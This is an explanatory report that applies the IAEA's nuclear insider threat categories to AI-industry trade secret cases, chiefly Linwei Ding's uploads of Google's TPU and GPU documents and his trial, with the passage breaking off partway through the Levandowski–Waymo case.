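# AI trade secret thefts and model leaks classified by insider type

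## The insider categories of nuclear security and how to apply them to a case

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation has trusted with access will misuse it or let somebody else misuse it. Nuclear operators have thought about this problem harder than most, because a person who handles enriched uranium daily does not have to break in to steal it. AI companies are in a comparable position because their staff work every day with valuable information. Much of what these companies own is information, including chip designs, source code, training methods, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it). Some staff have faced court cases over their handling of this information.

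The cases to classify are Linwei Ding's copying of files at Google, Anthony Levandowski's part in the dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving cars, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, and the 2025 lawsuits over people who moved between AI companies. No court or nuclear body has classified them by insider type, so any label is an inference from the facts. The definitions therefore need to be exact.

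### Who counts as an insider

The definitions come from *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (Nuclear Security Series No. 8-G (Rev. 1)), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2020 as non-binding guidance for its member states. The IAEA is the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. It defines an insider as a person with authorised access to a nuclear facility, its activities or sensitive information who could commit or facilitate a criminal or intentional unauthorised act against the facility.

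The word "could" marks a change from the first edition, the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2008), which defined an insider as an adversary and so excluded innocent people. Since 2020, "insider" has described a position that someone holds, and the IAEA calls a person who knowingly abuses that position an "insider adversary". The change allowed the scheme to include people whom an attacker uses without their knowledge, a type missing from the 2008 edition.

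Insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders, which are access, authority and knowledge. Access covers rooms, equipment and computer systems, including remote login. Authority is the right to carry out operations, and sometimes to direct other employees. Knowledge of the facility may include ways around its safeguards. One advantage can be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant may still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Besides employees, the IAEA counts vendors, contractors and inspectors with periodic access as insiders. It is less clear whether the term covers people outside an AI developer's staff to whom the developer gave a model or document under conditions. These people, who might be called authorised recipients, have the sensitive information but may never use the developer's own systems.

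### The categories and what they are for

An unwitting insider has no intent to commit a malicious act and is unaware that an adversary is exploiting them. The IAEA's example is an employee who clicks a link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source, giving an attacker information or access. Because the definition requires an adversary, someone who posts a confidential file on a public website by mistake, without anyone exploiting them, is not an unwitting insider and doesn't fit any of the other categories either.

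Insider adversaries act with awareness, intent and motivation, and the IAEA divides them by what they do. A passive insider gives another adversary information for use in a malicious act and takes no other part in it. An active non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit to carry out the act or assist it, for instance by stealing material, disabling an alarm or opening a door. An active violent insider does the same and is also willing to use physical force against personnel. Willingness to use force is hard to observe, and the IAEA notes that an insider may move from non-violent to violent as circumstances change. In a past case, "non-violent" can only mean there is no sign the person used force or was ready to.

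An insider's category does not depend on motive. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as reasons insiders act, but an engineer who copies a file because of blackmail belongs in the same category as one who copies it for money.

These categories are used to plan a facility's protection. A state can draw up a design basis threat, a description of the adversaries against which a facility's operator designs and evaluates its protection system. The operator then works through scenarios that pair a target with a type of insider, and the response depends on the type. The IAEA recommends the same response to a violent insider as to an attacker from outside. Operations staff may be able to deal with a non-violent insider. The response to a passive insider depends largely on whether someone notices when the insider obtains the information, when the insider passes it on, or only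 when an investigation is complete.

Planners also have to consider collusion, which is cooperation for a malicious purpose between insiders, or between an insider and an outsider. On a plain reading, a passive insider is always in collusion, because somebody else has to receive the information, while an active insider can work alone. The IAEA admits that scenarios with several insiders are hard to write because there are so many combinations of access, authority and knowledge. It suggests that operators evaluate measures that would hinder collusion, such as splitting duties and information so that no one person has enough of either.

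Thefts also differ in pace. Abrupt theft means taking the target, or a significant quantity of it, in a single act. Protracted theft means repeatedly taking small quantities, which may keep each removal below what instruments and inventory checks can detect. But each repetition gives someone another chance to notice, and the IAEA tells evaluators to allow for that. A thief can also combine the two methods by hoarding material in a hidden place on site and then carrying it all out at once.

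### The assumption that insiders stop

The categories include predictions about behaviour. The IAEA expects a passive insider to "likely cease involvement" if there is a high probability of being identified. It expects much the same of an active non-violent insider, who might risk detection but would likely not risk identification. Detection here means that someone notices an irregularity, such as a gap in the inventory, while identification means that they know who caused it.

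The IAEA's wording is inconsistent. In its advice on how to respond, it omits "likely" and writes that an active non-violent insider "will stop a malicious act if confronted or challenged". It also counts such an insider as neutralised once identified, so by this standard an operator succeeds if it can reliably identify the thief. The IAEA cites no cases in support.

This assumption is reasonable for a worker with a vial of uranium in his bag, who still has to get it past the gate. It seems weaker for files, because someone who uploaded them last month has already completed the theft, and identifying that person does not bring the copies back. The cases can begin to test whether people who take AI secrets stop when an employer questions them.

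### Six questions to ask of a case

The definitions can be applied to a case as six questions. The first four determine the insider's category, and the last two cover how the insider operated, which does not affect the category.

1. Was the person's access authorised? If not, he or she is an external adversary and the categories do not apply.
2. Did the person know what he or she was doing, and intend it? If not, was an adversary exploiting the person? A yes makes an unwitting insider, and a no makes an accident. Ill will towards the employer is unnecessary, because an intentional unauthorised act is enough.
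3. Did the person do more than supply information? If not, the insider is passive.
4. Did the person use force against personnel, or show a readiness to? This separates violent from non-violent among active insiders.
5. Who else took part, inside or outside?
6. Was it one act or many?

Two of these categories are awkward to apply to AI companies. Although the IAEA lists sensitive information among the things an insider might steal, it defined the third category, the passive insider, with a separate malicious act in mind. The information is a means to that act, as a guard's rota is a means of reaching the vault. At an AI company, the adversary may want the information itself, so telling a rival about it comes close to stealing it.

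The sixth question depends on quantity. Careful weighing can reveal that uranium has left a plant. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. The evidence is in records of who moved what, which companies collect with data loss prevention software (programs that monitor and log transfers out of the network). There is also no agreed "significant quantity" of files, since one document might be worth more than ten thousand others. The IAEA concedes that physical barriers may not protect computer systems well, and for those systems it emphasizes prevention, detection and response.

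### A worked example: Leonid Smirnov at Luch

In 1992 the chemical engineer Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from his workplace, the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) put the amount at about 1.5 kilograms, enriched to 90%, and treat the theft as the first case in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons.

Smirnov described his method in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title has his first name wrong). He weighed the uranium and kept the accounts himself. The plant wrote off around 3% as "irretrievable losses", the spills and residues that any such process leaves. A careful worker lost less, and Smirnov reckoned he could keep around 1% a month for himself. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial, cleaned it, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and put it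 in his pocket. Nobody searched bags at the exit, which had no radiation detectors. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he took the vial back to the plant and threw it in with the waste to be burned.

Investigators later found 1,538 grams, or about 26 vials at roughly 60 grams each. That is consistent with the 25 to 30 removals that Camp counts in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, although Smirnov said he sometimes took two vials at a time, which would mean fewer trips. He remembered the thefts as lasting three and a half months, but Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that they lasted five months, starting in May.

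Accounts of the arrest differ more. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* dates the seizure at the Podolsk railway station to 9 October 1992, a Friday, which matches the day Smirnov remembered. Smirnov said the police had come for some neighbours who had stolen batteries from their own factory, and he happened to be standing with them on his way to Moscow, carrying the uranium in lead-wrapped containers. According to Atomic Archive, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. Either way, Camp points out, the plant's management had not noticed that any uranium was missing. Smirnov received three years' probation.

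Smirnov was an active, non-violent insider who committed a protracted theft alone. His access was authorised, and he had all three advantages: he could reach the material, he was responsible for dispensing it, and he knew exactly how much could go missing without showing up in the accounts. He acted knowingly and deliberately; inflation had eroded his salary, and he wanted a refrigerator and a stove. He was active because he removed the uranium himself, by stealth, and supplied information to nobody. Nothing suggests he used force. He told no one, not even his family, and had no buyer lined up, so there was no collusion. The theft was protracted because he took small amounts over months.

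The case does not test the assumption about stopping. Smirnov told Frontline that if a colleague had voiced a suspicion, he would have understood that the thefts could not go on. The IAEA would predict this, but he was guessing, four years later, about something that never happened. He stopped because he had passed 1,200 grams, the amount he had read about in a newspaper story on another theft, and because he was losing his nerve. He had already stopped stealing when the police confronted him, and he told them at once that he was carrying uranium.

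### Trade secrets and economic espionage

The IAEA's categories describe conduct, whereas an American prosecutor has to prove a crime, and the two do not match exactly. The starting point is the trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, publishes model jury instructions. Its *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* requires prosecutors to show reasonable protective measures, but not to prove that the secret never got out. Facts that an employee carries away in memory can qualify as trade secrets. Skills and talents developed on the job cannot, so a researcher who changes companies is free to take them to a competitor.

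Congress made taking a trade secret two separate crimes, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. They cover nearly the same acts, including stealing, copying, downloading, uploading or sending a secret, knowingly receiving a stolen one, and attempting or conspiring to do any of these. They differ in what the defendant must have intended or known.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
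|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or an entity or agent of one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not required |
| Longest prison term for an individual | 10 years | 15 years |

Knowing that a foreign government would benefit is enough for the espionage charge, even if that was not the defendant's aim. The benefit need not be economic. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* explains that a company can stand in for the government if the state substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Its commentary recommends the instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity", which seems to require government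 involvement in the theft. But before the Ding trial, Judge Vince Chhabria held that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

The prosecution can base its case on the defendant's own plans, so courts have to decide how much evidence of those plans is enough. *United States v. Zheng* (2024) involved an engineer who took turbine designs from his American employer. He had set up two businesses in China, asked local governments there for funding, and explained to them how the ventures fitted national policy. The appeals court found this evidence sufficient to show, on a conspiracy charge, that he intended to benefit a foreign government.

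The intended beneficiary of a theft does not change the insider's category. An engineer who secretly uploads his employer's files is an active non-violent insider whether he means to help Beijing or only himself. A conviction under section 1831 does not establish collusion with a government, since the government may know nothing about the theft. A conviction for completed theft under section 1831 or 1832 does settle the second question on the list, whether the insider was witting, because both crimes require the defendant to have acted knowingly.

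### How well proved is it?

Smirnov confessed, and reporters and analysts have studied his case for decades. The evidence in the AI cases is much more uneven, so it helps to rank the facts by how well they are supported.

Facts that a defendant admitted in a guilty plea carry the most weight, because the person with the most to lose conceded them before a judge. But a plea establishes only what its wording covers, so a plea to a single count does not settle the other accusations.

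Facts found by a jury come next, provided the verdict still stands. A jury in a criminal trial must find every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt, but a judge can throw out the verdict afterwards, as happened with part of Ding's conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Such a ruling means that the evidence could not support the verdict, not that the thing never happened, so the claim becomes an allegation again. A verdict that survives the trial judge may still be overturned on appeal, and Ding is appealing against what remains of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

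Allegations in a complaint, or in an indictment that has not reached a verdict, rank below that. They can be very detailed, with file names and times from a company's logs, which makes them seem more solid than they are. They are still one side's account, and the other side may not have replied. Claims reported only in the press or online, without any legal process in which the accused could contest them, rank last.

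The ranking determines how much confidence to place in a classification, not which category applies. A complaint alleging that an employee disguised files and sent them to a private account describes an active non-violent insider, though no such insider existed if the allegation is false. The evidence can also be stronger for some parts of a case than for others. For example, if a defendant admits taking a file but the claim that a rival asked for it remains an allegation, "active" is well supported and "in collusion" is not.

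## Theft in small steps by an active insider: Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei (Leon) Ding was a software engineer at Google who uploaded confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account while he looked for a new career in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, so the evidence in his case is firmer than in most accusations of AI theft. The judge has since thrown out half of the convictions, and both sides are appealing. But they disagree mainly about whom Ding meant to benefit and whether the documents were trade secrets, and his lawyers did not dispute that he copied them.

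### Ding's job and the first uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's data centres, and his duties included making graphics processing units (GPUs, chips widely used to train AI models) work efficiently. Google also designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and links thousands of them into a single supercomputer. It restricted sensitive documents about these systems to staff whose duties related to them, including Ding. The employment agreement he signed required him to keep such information strictly confidential, use it only for Google's benefit and take no outside work that conflicted with Google's business.

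The Wire China, a news site that covered the trial, reports that Ding's search for other work began in August 2020, when he started exchanging messages with a recruiter in China. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. In April 2022 the recruiter proposed a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke in May.

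Ding uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022 and continued uploading periodically until 2 May 2023. According to the indictment, he copied data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him evade immediate detection.

It is unclear whether somebody recruited Ding to steal. Rongshu's offer reached him on about 13 June 2022, 23 days after the first upload, and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and stock. His call with Yuan may well have come before the upload, since the recruiter had suggested 5 May. That timing is suspicious, but it would also fit an engineer who had decided by himself to take his work with him. In the messages reported from the trial, Yuan never asks for files. He did ask Ding that August to brief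 his team about Google's internal library, and Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once one had left the job.

### A second career in China

Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, while still employed by Google. In December he began attending meetings to raise money for Rongshu. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and he and Yuan drew up a plan for a supercomputer that could train large language models. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing". Several prominent investors met them in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding resigned from Rongshu at the end of April.

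By 30 May 2023 Ding was acting as chief executive of Zhisuan, his own venture, and had applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. He did not incorporate the company until October, so accounts of its founding give different dates. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accused Ding of stealing secrets that included the design specifications for Google's own cluster management system.

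Prosecutors told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well. His application listed a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the reference, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program, though it is unclear whether the call took place. He also supplied a product video in which, prosecutors said, he explained technology that Google had built.

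On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. He claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a platform of tens of thousands of AI chips. Five days later he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google knew nothing about his role at either company.

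Four days before the pitch, according to the indictment, Ding had signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never provided the capital.

### The interview, the tip and the search

Ding was still in China on 2 December 2023 when he uploaded another 66 files, this time to a second personal account. Google's security staff noticed the upload and, because some of the files contained information about employees, suspected he might be leaving and hoping to take colleagues with him.

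Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he did not think Ding was in the office. Ding told him that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and that he had no other job and was not looking for one. Ding then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, which stated that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job. Fuller closed the case, but the affidavit was false. More than 1,000 confidential files from 2022 and 2023 were still in Ding's first account, where the FBI found them in January.

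On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned by email. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. If this refers to the email resignation, he downloaded them after swearing that he no longer had any such files.

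An unidentified person outside Google then told the company about the pitch in Beijing. The indictment dates this to "on or about" 29 December, while The Wire China's account suggests late in the evening of the 28th. Google suspended Ding's network access, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. The morning after the suspension, he came to the office on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of exported PDFs from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. Security staff collected the laptop and his phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight.

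The interview gives some evidence on the IAEA's assumption that an active non-violent insider stops when someone confronts him. Ding is not reported to have uploaded more files from Google's network after 8 December, so in a narrow sense he may have stopped. But he lied, kept what he had and apparently moved it to his own computer afterwards. On 28 December he also tried to open a series of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to see. The interview was an imperfect test, though, because Fuller's investigation concerned only the 66 files. Google had identified Ding but missed most of the theft, and he could have concluded that it had not noticed the rest.

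### How many files he took

Published totals vary widely, largely because prosecutors counted different things at different times. They cited more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. By the end of the trial, the total was 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. That total covers the uploads between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

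Prosecutors called only 105 of these documents trade secrets, about one in twelve. Those 105 came to 2,425 pages, about one page in six. The Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages" refers to this smaller set. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions over 14,000 files, which is probably the number of pages.

The indictment grouped the secrets into seven categories. Three concerned Google's TPUs and the software that manages them, two its GPU systems, and two a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Prosecutors charged Ding by category, not by document, so a guilty verdict on all seven does not necessarily mean the jurors considered every one of the 105 documents a secret.

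From May through July 2022, Ding uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the alleged trade secrets. He seems to have uploaded most of the remaining secrets in a second batch in 2023, at about the time he was preparing to launch Zhisuan.

### What Google's controls recorded

Ding first uploaded files on 21 May 2022, 587 days before the discovery on 29 December 2023. He uploaded files off and on for the first 346 days, and they then stayed in his account for the remaining 241 without Google's knowledge.

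The controls in the table come from the indictment and from The Wire China's report of the trial.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Access only for staff whose duties related to the material | Ding's duties did, so he could open the documents |
| Monitoring of file transfers | The logs recorded the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but nobody acted on them; Google noticed the 66 files of December 2023 within six days |
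| Limits on network access from China | Ding was in China when he uploaded the 66 files |
| Badge readers | They registered Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China |
| Comparison of badge and computer locations | Google did not flag the mismatch |
| Cameras at the entrance | They filmed another employee scanning the badge; investigators reviewed the footage on about 29 December |
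| Interview and signed statement | Ding lied, and Google closed the case |

Google already had much of this evidence before it received the tip. It then found the uploads by searching Ding's activity history. A similar search on 8 December would probably have revealed them three weeks earlier, and perhaps before he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google had also designed an alert, which the indictment calls an "Impossible Location Signal", for employees whose badge and computer appear to be in different places, as Ding's did on three days in one week.

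Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific". In Google's defence, its software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. If each file counts as one event, the 129 files of the first day were about one event in 46,000. No human could review that many events, so Google depended on software to flag suspicious activity. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that Ding's way of copying documents made this harder.

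Leonid Smirnov had a similar advantage at Luch, because his thefts were hidden among losses that the plant expected. At Google, though, the logs still held the details of each upload a year and a half later. Investigators couldn't use them to bring the files back, but they could reconstruct the theft, whereas what is known about the Luch case depends heavily on what Smirnov chose to tell people.

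### The defence's case

Ding pleaded not guilty to every charge. Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, told the jury that he might have been a bad employee but that this was not a crime. The defence said that, like many engineers in Silicon Valley, he had planned his own company before leaving a large one. It also said that he had taken copious notes about his work and private life since his first day at Google, and that he kept notes to help him remember what he had done there.

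The defence also argued that none of the 105 documents was a trade secret. Krsulich said that Google's patents had already made much of the technology public, and that some pages, such as one with a cartoon, should not have been marked "Confidential". She compared the documents to single pieces of a puzzle, which had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the whole. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, said it was "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from what Ding had taken.

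The defence's best point was that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent any of the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. That leaves open how much Google lost, but it does not show that he had no plans to use the files. He downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he was due to move to China, and he was telling people there that he could replicate Google's platform.

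The jurors had to decide whether the information qualified as trade secrets and whether Ding took it knowingly, intending to benefit someone other than Google. They did not have to decide whether anyone else received it, because under the statute an insider can complete a theft without passing anything on. The same is true under the IAEA's definitions.

### From four counts to fourteen, and back to seven

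The first indictment, dated 5 March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that Ding was then arrested in Newark, California. On 4 February 2025 a grand jury replaced the four counts with fourteen, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage requires an intended or known benefit to a foreign government.

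Ding's trial opened in January 2026. On 29 January, the jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts after deliberating for about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

Ding then asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria refused in an order of 29 June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But he put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

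Prosecutors had plenty of evidence that Ding was courting the Chinese state, but it came from the last months of 2023, and he had finished uploading the secrets that April. In November he showed colleagues a presentation that cited national policies on AI. In December he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits people with foreign expertise, and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level in computing. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. This evidence looks much like what the appeals court accepted in *Zheng*, the turbine case, but at a hearing after the trial Chhabria said that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

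Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had the plan in mind from May 2022. They also argued that the same crime continued through his download of the files in December 2023, by which time his interest in government customers was well documented. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete in April and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft of trade secrets. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, agreed and said that prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

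On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. He found that, at most, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that he called it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers, concludes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

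Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the partial acquittal, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Twelve days later, when he sentenced Ding on the seven remaining counts, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He may have been describing Ding's plans for the files the first time and the copying the second.

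On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, Ding's lawyers for three months of home confinement, and the probation office for six months at most, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on the sentencing. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

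Reports disagree about Ding's fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Soha both give $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000. The lower figure is more likely, since it appears in the specialist legal coverage and the higher one may be a typo with an extra zero. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

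Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies, declaring that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. Officials rather than a court made that decision, and it adds no public evidence that the files reached anyone.

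### Ding's category

Ding was an active non-violent insider who committed a protracted theft. His job gave him authorised access, and the jury found that he acted knowingly. He was active because he copied and uploaded the documents himself, and non-violent because there is no sign that he used force or was prepared to.

Ding is still an active insider even though the espionage charge failed, because the category does not depend on who benefits. If the appeals court restores the seven counts, his sentence will probably be longer, but the access he had and the documents he copied will be the same. Chhabria ruled that the evidence of one motive was too weak, but the theft was still deliberate and Ding still took an active part in it.

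A successful appeal by Ding would matter more, though mainly to how well proved the case is. If the appeals court decided that the documents were not trade secrets, the theft convictions would be overturned. However, the IAEA's definition requires only an intentional unauthorised act, and copying confidential files to a personal account in breach of one's terms of employment could still qualify. The logs and the false affidavit would remain as evidence, and the defence has never claimed that somebody else made the uploads. The jury's finding that he acted knowingly would no longer stand, so his intent would have to be argued again from those facts.

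The label "protracted" fits because Ding removed files repeatedly over almost a year and no single upload contained most of what he took. However, 129 files in a day is not obviously the small quantity that the IAEA has in mind, although it was small compared with Google's daily traffic and was only about a tenth of his eventual total. Each upload completed a theft because Ding's personal cloud account was already outside Google's control. Chhabria reached much the same view for legal purposes when he said that the crime was complete in April. The case therefore differs from hoarding on site before a single removal, though it looks a little like it if the cloud account is treated as the store and the December download as the exit.

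No one has proved that Ding colluded with anyone in taking the files. The indictments name no other defendant, and nothing reported from the trial shows that Yuan or MiraclePlus knew about the uploads. Evidence that one of Ding's business partners had asked for the documents would add collusion to the case but would not change his insider category. Someone inside Google did help him with one smaller deception.

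### The intern who scanned Ding's badge

On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in California. Fuller interviewed Ding in China on the last of those days. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans while he was travelling, so that he would appear to be working from the office. The indictment does not name the employee, whom trial reports describe as Ding's intern or former intern.

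She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She also said that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google began requiring staff to return to the office in 2023. If so, she may have seen the request as a favour to someone avoiding an attendance rule.

The intern who scanned Ding's badge doesn't fit any of the IAEA's categories well. She resembles an unwitting insider in that, by her own account, she didn't know that Ding was stealing from Google or building a company, and he was using her to hide where he was. But she knew that the badge record would be false, because the purpose of scanning his badge was to create a false record. The employee in the IAEA's example of an unwitting insider, who clicks on a link in a deceptive email, doesn't know that anything improper is going on.

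Calling her an active insider would make the category too broad to be useful for finding thieves. The argument for doing so is that she knowingly used deceit in an unauthorised act. Read strictly, the definition would cover a false attendance record, which she and Ding would have colluded in making, but it would also cover any Google employee who had ever swiped a badge for a friend.

The employee who scanned Ding's badge knowingly helped falsify his attendance record, but she was at most an unwitting participant in the theft and contributed little to it. Ding had finished the main series of uploads seven months before she first scanned the badge, so she could only help him hide his absence while he looked for investors and prepared to leave. There is no evidence that she intended to help him steal anything, and the indictment charges only Ding. She therefore falls between unwitting and active,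 and the label depends on which act one is classifying.

Her case also points to a gap in the usual advice on unwitting insiders. Training people to recognise deceptive emails would not have helped, because she knew what she was doing and Ding misled her only about his reason for asking. It would be more useful to teach staff that badge records are also security evidence, and that a colleague who asks for a false one may be hiding something more serious than an absence.

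## Bulk copying before departure: Levandowski, Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski, a manager on Google's self-driving car project, took roughly ten times as many files from Google as Ding did, and he copied nearly all of them on one day in December 2015. He resigned the next month, and in August 2016 Uber bought his new company, Otto, for a reported $680 million. The self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016 and sued Uber two months later. The companies settled in 2018 before a jury could reach a verdict, so Uber's part in the affair is not well proved. Levandowski's part is fairly well proved because he pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document.

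Much of the dispute concerned lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Most companies working on self-driving cars bought lidar from suppliers, while Google designed its own.

### His last weeks at Google

Levandowski joined Google in 2007, helped found its self-driving project and was leading the project's lidar engineers when he left, according to his criminal indictment, *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2019). The project kept its circuit board designs on a server called SVN, and employees had to email the administrator for a username and password to use it.

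In its complaint against Uber, Waymo (2017) alleged that Levandowski looked up instructions for reaching this server on 3 December 2015. On 11 December he installed the necessary software on his work laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files. They totalled 9.7 gigabytes, about 2 of which concerned lidar.

Waymo alleged that Levandowski attached a memory card to his work laptop for about eight hours on 14 December. Prosecutors said that he moved the files to his personal laptop that day, so he may have used the card to transfer them. Four days later, according to Waymo, he reformatted the work laptop, used it for a few minutes and never used it again. Between October 2015 and January 2016, he also downloaded at least 20 documents directly to his personal laptop from Google Drive, where the project kept its presentations and spreadsheets.

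By then his plans for his own company were well advanced. Waymo said that the company had a registered web address by November, and that by January Levandowski had told colleagues he planned to "replicate" Waymo's technology at a competitor. He allegedly met senior Uber executives at their headquarters on 14 January. His company was formed the next day as 280 Systems, and he resigned from Waymo without notice on 27 January.

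What happened to the 14,000 files afterwards is unclear. The best evidence is the *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016), which the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg wrote for lawyers acting for Uber and Otto before the sale went through. Stroz found that about 24,000 files and folders in an SVN folder on Levandowski's personal laptop had gone into the trash on 14 December, the day he allegedly copied the files there. The total may be higher than 14,000 because it includes folders. Stroz thought Levandowski could have been trying in good faith to clear Google's material off his laptop before leaving.

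But there may have been another copy, because Levandowski seems to have backed up the laptop to a storage device at home. He told Stroz that the device's five disks held Google source code, design files and laser files, and that he had not opened this material after January 2015, eleven months before the bulk download. He said he had the disks shredded in March 2016, so nobody can check which files were on them.

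### What he admitted and what Waymo alleged

In August 2019 a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or attempting to steal trade secrets, one for each of 33 files.

| Counts | Files | Date of download |
|---|---|---|
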